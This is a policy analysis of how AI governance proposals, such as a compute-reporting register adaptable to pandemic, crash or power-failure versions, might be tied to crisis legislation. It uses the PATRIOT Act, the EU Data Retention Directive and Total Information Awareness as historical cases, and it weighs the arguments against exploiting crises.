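In a recession, legislators would ask whether AI was making it worse. Federal law already makes employers with 100 or more staff give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, and a bill from Senators Hawley and Warner would require big companies to report layoffs caused by AI. New York added a question about automation to its own layoff form in 2025. Layoffs caused by AI are hard to define, because a company may dismiss 200 people after losing customers and then use AI to avoid rehiring them. Employers also have reasons to answer wrongly, since blaming AI may impress investors and denying it avoids a bad headline. Asking about tasks ("which work will software now do?") would give better data than asking about causes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that an OpenAI paper on industrial policy made more than two dozen more ambitious suggestions, some of them about the whole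 economy, but the 13-page paper is far from being legislative text.

### One reporting duty for three crises

A duty to report large compute use is a good test of whether one text can serve several crises, because a nearly finished version exists. On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months. The same applied to anyone acquiring a cluster of connected machines capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The bureau would then have asked about security, ownership of the weights and safety test results, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

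The Bureau of Industry and Security had not finished its reporting rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) had objected to using compute thresholds, and the objection has become stronger as developers build more capable models with less compute. The rule's legal wording is still the best available starting point for a new draft.

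A shorter version for emergencies could read as follows. The terms in italics change with the crisis, and everything else stays.

> 1. Anyone who owns or operates a *reportable site* in the United States shall notify the Agency within 30 days after this section takes effect, and every three months after that.
> 2. The notice shall give the site's owner, operator, location and total computing power, together with the *crisis details*.
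> 3. The owner or operator shall answer the Agency's questions within the *answer time*.
> 4. The Agency shall keep each notice confidential but may share it with the *partner agencies*.
> 5. The Agency shall review the definitions in this section every year.

| Term | Pandemic | Crash | Power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable site | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, and any site that trains a biological model with more than 10²³ operations | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, and smaller ones that secure a loan of $1 billion or more | Data centres that can draw 75 megawatts or more |
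| Crisis details | Spare capacity that medical researchers could borrow, and results of tests for biological risk | Loans secured on the site or its chips, the lenders and the largest customers | Maximum draw, backup supply, time needed to cut the load and a 24-hour contact |
| Answer time | 7 days | 14 days | 24 hours |
| Partner agencies | Health department and CAISI | Treasury and bank regulators | Energy Department and grid operators |

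The pandemic version has a legitimate purpose besides addressing biological risk. In March 2020 the White House helped set up a consortium that lent supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers, and officials repeating this in a new pandemic would need to know who had capacity to lend. The 10²³ threshold for biological models comes from the 2023 executive order, and the bureau had planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

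The crash version requires little that is unusual, because the bureau's industry surveys normally include questions on finances and employment, and a question on AI and jobs could go into the same form in a recession. The power version changes most because a grid operator cares about megawatts. A cluster at the 2024 threshold would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and, with cooling, perhaps 140 megawatts. Newer chips need less electricity for the same computing, so a powerful cluster could eventually fall below the 75-megawatt threshold, which would also cover many sites that do no AI work.

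All three versions leave out the duty to report plans for training a large model, and only the pandemic version keeps any question about safety tests. A bank failure or a blackout gives officials no reason to ask how a model behaves, so the text that fits these crises is a register of computers, which is much less than the 2024 rule. The register would still help with oversight of frontier AI, because it would list most of the places where anyone could train a model with 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, could perform that many in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. A later law could add the requirements that these versions omit.

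The bureau's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies for national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes energy production and homeland security. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, finds that it extends even to renewable energy, so the version for a power crisis has a solid basis. A pandemic is a reasonable fit too. A House bill to overhaul the act, which a committee approved 41 to 0, would put more emphasis on public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A financial crash fits the act least well, so that version should go into a new statute.

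Relying on the act has two drawbacks. The first is that its powers can lapse, as they did for some weeks in late 2025, even though Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. Congress had set most of the act to expire again on 30 September 2026. Newsroom America reported that the bureau announced a new survey under the act on 16 November, which suggests that the bureau considered the power still available. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would put the overhaul into the defence bill, which could also include the reporting duty. The second drawback is political. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy, and a register of computers justified by a virus would be another example.

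### Scoring the pairs

Each score below estimates the chance that a proposal passes if the crisis it is matched with occurs. It is the chance that politicians accept the link between the two, multiplied by the chance that the proposal passes once they do. The earlier worked estimate used the same method and gave 10%. All the figures are illustrative judgements. The first chance depends on how easily a supporter could state the link in a sentence, and the second depends on official support, existing law and the strength of opponents.

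| Proposal | Crisis | Link accepted | Passes after that | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-synthesis screening for all suppliers | Pandemic | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Register of data centres | Power failure | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Data on AI and jobs | Recession | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Suspending state rules for AI medical tools | Pandemic | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Powers to curtail data centres | Power failure | 60% | 40% | 24% |
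| AI questions in incident reports | Cyberattack | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Security for model weights | War | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Disclosure of AI companies' debts | Crash | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Faster permits for sites with their own power | Price shock | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Compute reporting, power version | Power failure | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Chip tracking | War | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Rescue conditions | Crash | 20% | 60% | 12% |
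| Testing AI models for biological risk | Pandemic | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Identifiers for models and agents | Crash | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Failure plans for AI companies | Crash | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Compute reporting, pandemic version | Pandemic | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Compute reporting, crash version | Crash | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Limits on military and police use | War | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Suspending all state AI laws | Any | 10% | 10% | 1% |

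Rescue conditions have a low link figure because most crashes would not involve rescuing an AI company. In a crash that did, these conditions would rank near the top.

Adapting the compute reporting text to more kinds of crisis raises its chance of passing. If each kind of crisis again has a 20% chance of occurring within three years, the power version alone has a 4% chance of passing in that time, and all three versions together have about 6.3%. Gene-synthesis screening, with one crisis and no adaptation, has 7%. A proposal that fits one crisis closely can therefore be more likely to pass than one that fits three loosely, though the extra versions are still worth having when they take only an afternoon to write.

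### Proposals with no honest link

Several of the proposals that matter most to AI safety advocates do not help with any of the six crises. A licence for frontier AI, a ban on superintelligence, a treaty that limits training runs and a duty to publish safety plans all address dangers from AI itself. A supporter could attach one of them to a must-pass bill after a flood, but could not truthfully say it would help with floods. Opponents would point this out, and officials who felt misled might be slower to listen after an AI accident. These proposals need ordinary legislation, state laws or an incident in which AI caused the harm.

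Suspending all state AI laws has the same problem, since a state rule on, say, hiring software does not slow the response to an earthquake. A waiver for named tools in a declared emergency does have a real connection to the crisis. Supporters of full pre-emption would do better with a negotiated package like the Obernolte-Trahan draft. That draft is 269 pages long (Zvi, 2026, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*), which is far too long to slip into a relief bill.

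The kind of crisis that suits whistleblower protection for AI employees, a corporate scandal, is missing from the list. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress protected employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. Another large corporate scandal, in any industry, would be a reasonable occasion to extend that protection to engineers who report a dangerous model.

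## Acting after a crisis, and when to hold back

Supporters can match a proposal to a kind of crisis years in advance, but they learn whether it fits only when a crisis occurs. Suppose they have drafted a proposal for a register of data centres, to be used after a power failure. When a blackout happens, they have to find out whether a register would have helped, get the text to the right officials if so, and be willing to drop it if not.

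### The first two days

Early explanations of a disaster are often wrong, so the first task is to check the supposed cause. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed ETA, a Basque separatist group, and persuaded the UN Security Council to name ETA in a resolution that day. The evidence soon pointed to Islamist extremists, and three days after the attack voters removed the governing party, which had been ahead in the polls. Researchers still disagree about how many votes the party lost because of the false accusation. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, many people suspected a cyberattack, but the Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of one.

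Nobody can confirm the cause of a blackout in two days, but supporters of the register can quickly find out what officials lacked. They could call a grid operator and ask whether staff knew which large sites they could disconnect, and whether knowing would have made a difference. If the operator already had a good list, there is no case for the register and its supporters should stop pushing for it.

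Meanwhile, a lawyer should update the text, because agencies change their names, Congress amends the statutes a draft refers to, and thresholds for computing power go out of date. Clauses unrelated to the crisis should be removed, including those supporters like best.

Supporters also need to call the one or two officials who already know the proposal. Waiting for a decent interval is risky because other people won't wait. The Senate adopted a surveillance amendment two days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and Congress approved $40 billion in emergency spending the next day. But starting a press campaign while rescuers are still looking for survivors would be wrong, and would probably fail too.

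### The first two weeks

In 2001 Ashcroft and Leahy exchanged drafts eight days after the September 11 attacks. Anyone who arrived with a text later had to offer it as an amendment to somebody else's. Supporters should therefore use the first week to look for a bill that could carry their proposal. They should list every bill likely to pass within about two months, with its amendment deadline and the people who control its text. They should also check the procedural rules. In the US House, an amendment normally has to concern the same subject as the bill, although leaders can waive this. The Senate is usually looser.

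The people to brief are those a minister or committee chair will ask for advice, such as agency lawyers, committee staff and budget officials. Besides the one-page summary and the full text, they need a cost estimate and a copy of the existing law with the changes marked. A marked copy would have answered Leahy's complaint in 2001 about an unreadable clause. Asking them what is wrong with the draft is also useful, because people are more likely to defend a clause they have rewritten.

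When supporters hand over the text, they should publish a short statement of its origins, which can cover who wrote it and when, who paid for the work, who would gain from the proposal, and whether a legislature has already rejected it. They should also admit what the proposal would not have done. For the register, they might write, "We wrote this in 2025, and it would not have prevented the blackout."

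Journalists and opponents can usually trace a proposal's text, and its history looks much worse if they find it before its backers disclose it. Keeping quiet can still be tempting, because House members side with donors more often when a disaster dominates the news.

### The first three months

Harmful changes often enter a bill late in negotiations, when few people are still reading it. Someone should compare each new version with the published one and tell the sponsors what has changed. Supporters should decide beforehand which safeguards they will not give up, and say publicly that they will oppose the bill without them. They should also ask for a hearing, even a short one, at which an opponent can testify.

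Supporters of a proposal do best to suggest a review date before opponents demand one, because whoever suggests it first has more influence over what the review will examine. An agency that will receive accident reports from AI developers should start gathering evidence for that review early by recording how many reports it gets now. Otherwise, nobody will be able to judge in three years whether the reporting duty made a difference.

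If the proposal passes, the work moves to the agency that writes the detailed rules. If there is no progress after three months, supporters should look for signs that the chance to pass it has gone. The response to the 2008 crash took 22 months, so a slow start isn't proof of failure.

### Signs that the opening has closed

By early 2003 the Justice Department had drafted a second, broader PATRIOT Act, which critics called Patriot II. In July, a person familiar with the department's plans said it was "dead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience*. The article describes several signs that would be useful to watch for after any crisis:

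- Legislators start taking back what they granted. The House voted 309 to 118 to stop funding "sneak-and-peek" searches, in which investigators search a home and tell the owner later.
- An inquiry changes the explanation. A congressional report of nearly 900 pages showed that the intelligence agencies had badly mishandled clues before the attacks, which weakened the case for giving them more power.
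- Committees prefer supervising the old law to writing a new one.
- The official behind the first law leaves. Viet Dinh, the main thinker behind the PATRIOT Act, had gone back to teaching in May.
- Opponents have organised. Dozens of cities had passed resolutions against the Act, and the ACLU was running television advertisements.

An earlier sign is that the last bill that could have included the proposal has gone to a vote without it. Supporters should then return to ordinary campaigning rather than try to revive the alarm. The proposal may still get another chance, as a European plan to store phone records did after a second attack.

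### Europe's data retention law

European police wanted phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not of what people said. EU law generally required companies to delete such data once they no longer needed it to carry or bill a call. Two weeks after the Madrid bombings, EU leaders asked ministers to examine rules for keeping it. The connection to the bombings was reasonable, because records of unanswered calls had proved decisive in the Madrid investigation, according to DW's *EU Lawmakers Approve Anti-Terror Telecom Measures* (2005). The European Parliament still rejected the idea twice.

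On 7 July 2005, bombers attacked London's public transport, and 56 people died. Six days later, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2006/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), ministers called for common rules "as soon as possible". Britain held the EU's rotating presidency until the end of December and wanted the law finished by then. The Commission proposed it on 21 September. The European Parliament approved it 12 weeks later by 378 votes to 197, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

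Parliament changed its position under pressure from ministers, who had threatened to adopt a much tougher draft of their own, according to *Data Retention Directive adopted by JHA Council* (2006) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The leaders of the main political groups then accepted late amendments from the justice ministers. Among other concessions, Parliament gave up a requirement that governments repay companies for their costs. Alexander Alvaro, the German member who had led Parliament's work on the law, asked for his name to be taken off the text. The civil liberties group Statewatch called the process "a democratic travesty".

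The EU's top court annulled the directive on 8 April 2014. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the judges accepted that fighting terrorism and serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the stored data could help. They objected to how legislators had written the law:

- It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime and people bound by professional secrecy.
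- It left each country to define serious crime.
- It did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the data.
- It allowed storage for anything from six months to two years, with no criterion for choosing.
- It let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data.

Haste explains only part of this. The Commission had consulted police, companies and privacy experts before it proposed the law, and ministers had been discussing the subject since 2002. The gap on police access came largely from the choice of legal route. A Council decision on police matters would have needed every government's agreement. As a law on the internal market, the directive needed only a majority of governments plus the Parliament, but it could do little to regulate the police. Ireland, which wanted a tougher law and a veto, challenged that choice. The Court rejected the challenge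 in 2009 because the directive mainly regulated companies. In 2014 the Court annulled the directive, partly because it had no proper rules on police access.

After the directive was annulled, some countries kept their national versions, and in 2020 the Parliament was still asking the Commission to take them to court. Belgium lost two data retention laws after EU rulings, and a third is now before the Court. In September 2026, an adviser to the Court concluded that this one also goes too far (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). Police did not get what they wanted either, because the EU still has no common framework and a few countries have no retention rules at all (González Vidal and Mildebrath, *Towards new EU data retention rules*, 2026). A narrower law in 2006 would probably have served police better than the 12 years of litigation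 since the annulment.

### Two American plans that collapsed in 2003

**Total Information Awareness** was a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aimed to find terrorists by combining huge numbers of public and private records, including medical, school, travel and purchase data. It responded to the widespread belief that agencies had failed to connect what they knew before the September 2001 attacks. Its director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral whose convictions in the Iran-Contra scandal had been overturned on appeal.

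The programme began without public notice or a congressional hearing, according to the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights' *Imbalance of Powers* (2003). As criticism grew in late 2002, DARPA removed material from the programme's website, including staff biographies and a logo of an all-seeing eye above the globe. Senators from both parties objected, as did groups from the ACLU to the conservative Eagle Forum. In February 2003 Congress suspended the programme's funding until officials reported on its effects on civil liberties. The Pentagon changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name. That summer, critics discovered that the same office was funding an online market for bets on terrorist attacks, which gave Senator Ron Wyden another reason to press for its closure.

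Congress ended the Terrorism Information Awareness programme in September 2003. "The lights are out," said Wyden, as quoted in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). But Congress still funded "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). It described these tools only in a classified annex, and agencies could use them only abroad or against people who were not US citizens. In 2006 the reporter Shane Harris told Democracy Now! how parts of the programme had continued inside the intelligence agencies. Congress had stopped the domestic uses, but the technology survived under other names and with even less public scrutiny.

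The Patriot II bill never reached Congress. The Center for Public Integrity (2003) published a leaked copy on 7 February 2003, and Senator Leahy complained that Justice Department officials had been denying they were working on such a bill. *Patriot Act's Big Brother*, an article in The Nation, suggested that the administration was saving the bill until war with Iraq made it easier to pass. Nobody proved this, but the secrecy made it believable.

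The bill's contents made matters worse. Edgar's *Interested Persons Memo* (2003), a section-by-section analysis for the ACLU, listed 15 new death penalties, secret arrests, a DNA database and a way to strip Americans of citizenship for supporting groups that the government called terrorist. One section would have let the government share sensitive personal information with local police without any connection to terrorism. Another would have restricted what people could learn about dangerous chemicals at nearby plants. Edgar was writing as an advocate, but the department's bill contained many provisions he could object to.

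One idea from the Patriot II draft did better when its supporters pursued it separately. The draft would have let intelligence agents watch a suspected terrorist, including an American, who had no known ties to a foreign group. Senators had already been promoting a version that covered only foreigners, and Congress passed it in December 2004 as part of the law that reorganised the intelligence agencies after the 9/11 Commission's report.

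### The case against using crises

The economist Roger Congleton argues that governments make more mistakes in a crisis, which he describes as an unpleasant surprise that demands a quick response. Existing plans fit the situation badly, and there is little time to learn. Voters know even less than officials, so they can't correct them, and agencies and interest groups that do have information gain influence. Some mistakes then last because someone benefits from them. On this account, people who draft a proposal before a crisis have time to think, but the legislators who pass it during one do not, and they may trust it because it looks finished.

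In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs found that the US government grew during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. Agencies and their clients defend the new powers, and the public gets used to them. For example, Congress began requiring employers to withhold income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and the requirement remains.

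France and Denmark are more recent examples. In 2020 the EU's top court allowed blanket storage of communications records when a country faces a genuine threat to national security. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention plans*, argue that both countries have made this exception a permanent practice. They work for digital rights groups that oppose data retention, but the Court's adviser recognised the problem too. Looser rules can also become entrenched. Hospitals that use untested AI tools under an emergency waiver would come to depend on them, and the suppliers would lobby to keep the waiver.

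The most serious objection is about consent. In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), Naomi Klein argues that advocates of privatisation and spending cuts have used disasters to impose policies that voters would refuse in normal times. She treats Friedman's remark about ideas lying around as describing this method. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Friedman wrote that the disaster was an opportunity to radically reform the city's schools. Within about 19 months, by Klein's count, the local school board went from running 123 schools to running 4, while charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run, increased from 7 to 31.

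Economists at Tulane University later found that pupils' test results had improved substantially. The gains support the reform but do little to answer Klein's objection, because many of the affected families were still living elsewhere and had little say. Supporters of an AI rule passed after a crisis would face the same complaint even if the rule turned out to be wise.

Robert Kuttner, a co-founder of the magazine The American Prospect, made a similar charge in September 2026, calling the PATRIOT Act a wish list of "every previously rejected bad idea" for spying on Americans without warrants. "Every" is too strong, because Congress did not adopt access to encryption keys, a previously rejected idea, and the "significant purpose" test was new. The charge fits the data retention law better, since the Parliament had twice refused it.

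Klein's objection is weaker when a lobby, not the voters, blocked the proposal. Some AI proposals may be popular but stuck in committee, and a crisis could bring the law closer to what people want. Supporters who make this argument should have polls from before the crisis, because polls taken during it mostly measure alarm.

Advocates also lose trust when their proposal has only a weak link to the crisis. Investigators had used sneak-and-peek searches 47 times in about two years, including in cases unrelated to terrorism, and a spokesman for the amendment's sponsor said of the PATRIOT Act, "We rushed to judgment." But the damage was modest, since the vote against the searches never became law and Congress renewed most of the Act's powers in 2006. The Justice Department could withstand some distrust because Congress still needed it, but a committee misled by an AI safety group after a flood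 might not invite the group back.

Safety advocates' opponents have drafts ready too, including one for a ban on state AI laws. If attaching AI proposals to disasters becomes normal, the side with more lawyers and more allies in the congressional leadership will gain most. Safety advocates who hold back won't stop their opponents from attaching the ban to a crisis bill, but those who use the tactic themselves will find it harder to object.

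### How well the replies hold up

People who prepare proposals for a crisis can answer objections in four main ways. They can publish the text and hold hearings in advance, keep the proposal narrow, give it a time limit, and point out that somebody else's worse draft may pass instead. The table shows how far the first three applied in six cases.

| Case | Open debate beforehand | Narrow text | Time limit | Outcome |
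|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet tracing orders, US, 2001 | Yes, in 2000 | No | No | Permanent |
| Data Retention Directive, EU, 2006 | Partly | No | Review only | Court annulled it after eight years |
| Total Information Awareness, US | No | No | No | Congress ended it, but parts continued |
| Patriot II, US, 2003 | No | No | Never tested | Never introduced |
| Data retention act, UK, 2014 | No | No | Yes, end of 2016 | A broader law replaced it |
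| Exemption for COVID-19 medicines, EU, 2020 | Little | Yes | Yes | Ended as planned, with a late notice |

Publishing a proposal and holding hearings in advance answers much of Klein's objection, because people had a chance to refuse it. It also addresses Congleton's, because critics have time to find mistakes. But both answers apply only to the text that people saw. The tracing orders of 2001 passed without the court check that earlier bills had contained. The Commission consulted on data retention, but ministers then settled the final terms in private in the last few weeks. Early publication would answer these objections better if supporters also promised publicly to oppose any version without the main safeguards, which they rarely do. Secrecy did no better, since it gave critics of Total Information Awareness and Patriot II an extra argument.

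**Narrow text** has the strongest support from these cases. The EU exemption for medicines covered one disease and ended, while the data retention law covered almost everyone and was struck down in court. But drafters can make a broad law look narrow. Belgium's 2022 law limits some data storage to particular areas, but Berthélémy and Lund say the criteria cover nearly the whole country. The exception that let parts of Total Information Awareness continue was also narrowly worded, and the public could not read the annex that described it. A better test than the wording is to count the people, companies or AI systems the text would cover on its first day and publish the number.

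**Time limits** are the standard response to Higgs's argument, but their record is mixed. Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary sections permanent, and Farrier (2007), in *The Patriot Act's Institutional Story*, concludes that the second round of legislation gave the executive even more power than the first.

After the EU's judges struck down the directive, the British government rushed a replacement, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, through Parliament in four days in July 2014. As the Court of Appeal (2015) set out, the High Court declared the act's main section inconsistent with EU law a year later, because it lacked clear limits on access to the data and did not require independent approval for access. The EU's judges had found both faults in the directive. The act was due to expire at the end of 2016, which guaranteed a new law, and the government used the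 occasion to ask for wider powers. Before the act expired, Parliament replaced it with a permanent law that also covered records of the internet services people connect to.

The EU directive required a review but had no expiry date, and the review achieved even less. The Commission had to evaluate the directive by September 2010 and did so the following April, according to Parltrack's record. The EU's data protection supervisor then concluded that the law did not meet privacy requirements. But the directive did not force legislators to act, and they made no changes before the Court annulled it three years later.

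The reply advocates like best is that lawmakers may otherwise have **only bad drafts at hand**, which makes preparation a duty. The data retention case supports this up to a point. Members of the European Parliament had to choose between the ministers' compromise and a tougher law made without the Parliament, and most chose the compromise. But the Parliament's civil liberties committee had a better draft of its own, and it lost anyway because its supporters lacked the votes or the nerve to insist on it.

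This reply can also justify almost anything, since every advocate thinks the rival draft is worse. It is convincing only when supporters can name the other draft, point to the clause that would do harm and show that their own text would replace it. Otherwise they are adding a second hasty law to the first. Sometimes the most useful thing to have ready is an objection, such as a two-page note on why a waiver of AI testing rules should cover fewer systems.

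### When not to attach a proposal to a crisis

Supporters should leave a proposal out of the response to a crisis, however good it is, in any of these situations:

- **The link depends on a cause that nobody has confirmed.** They can wait for the inquiry and come back if it supports them. An inquiry into a blackout usually takes months, so this may mean missing the first bill.
- **An honest account of its origin would sink it.** If supporters would be embarrassed to publish who wrote the text, who paid and what it would not have prevented, the proposal depends on people not knowing.
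- **A legislature or the voters recently rejected it after a full debate, and the crisis adds no new reason.** Losing to a lobby in a committee that never held a vote is different.
- **The people it affects cannot take part.** A rule for AI tools in a disaster zone should wait until residents can comment, unless lives depend on it, and should then cover only the emergency.
- **Nobody could reverse it.** An order to release a model's weights to speed up research is one example, because no later law could recall the copies.
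- **It leaves the main safeguard for somebody else to write.** The data retention law left police access to national governments, and that gap helped to destroy it.
- **The agency that would run it is also handling the emergency.** A grid operator restoring power has no staff to set up a register that week. A start date six months later may solve this.
- **Negotiators have removed a safeguard that supporters had called essential.** They should then say so publicly and oppose the bill, even if it still carries their proposal's name.
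- **An ordinary bill has a fair chance within a year or so.** The ordinary route allows hearings and amendments, and a law that passes that way is harder to attack as a trick.
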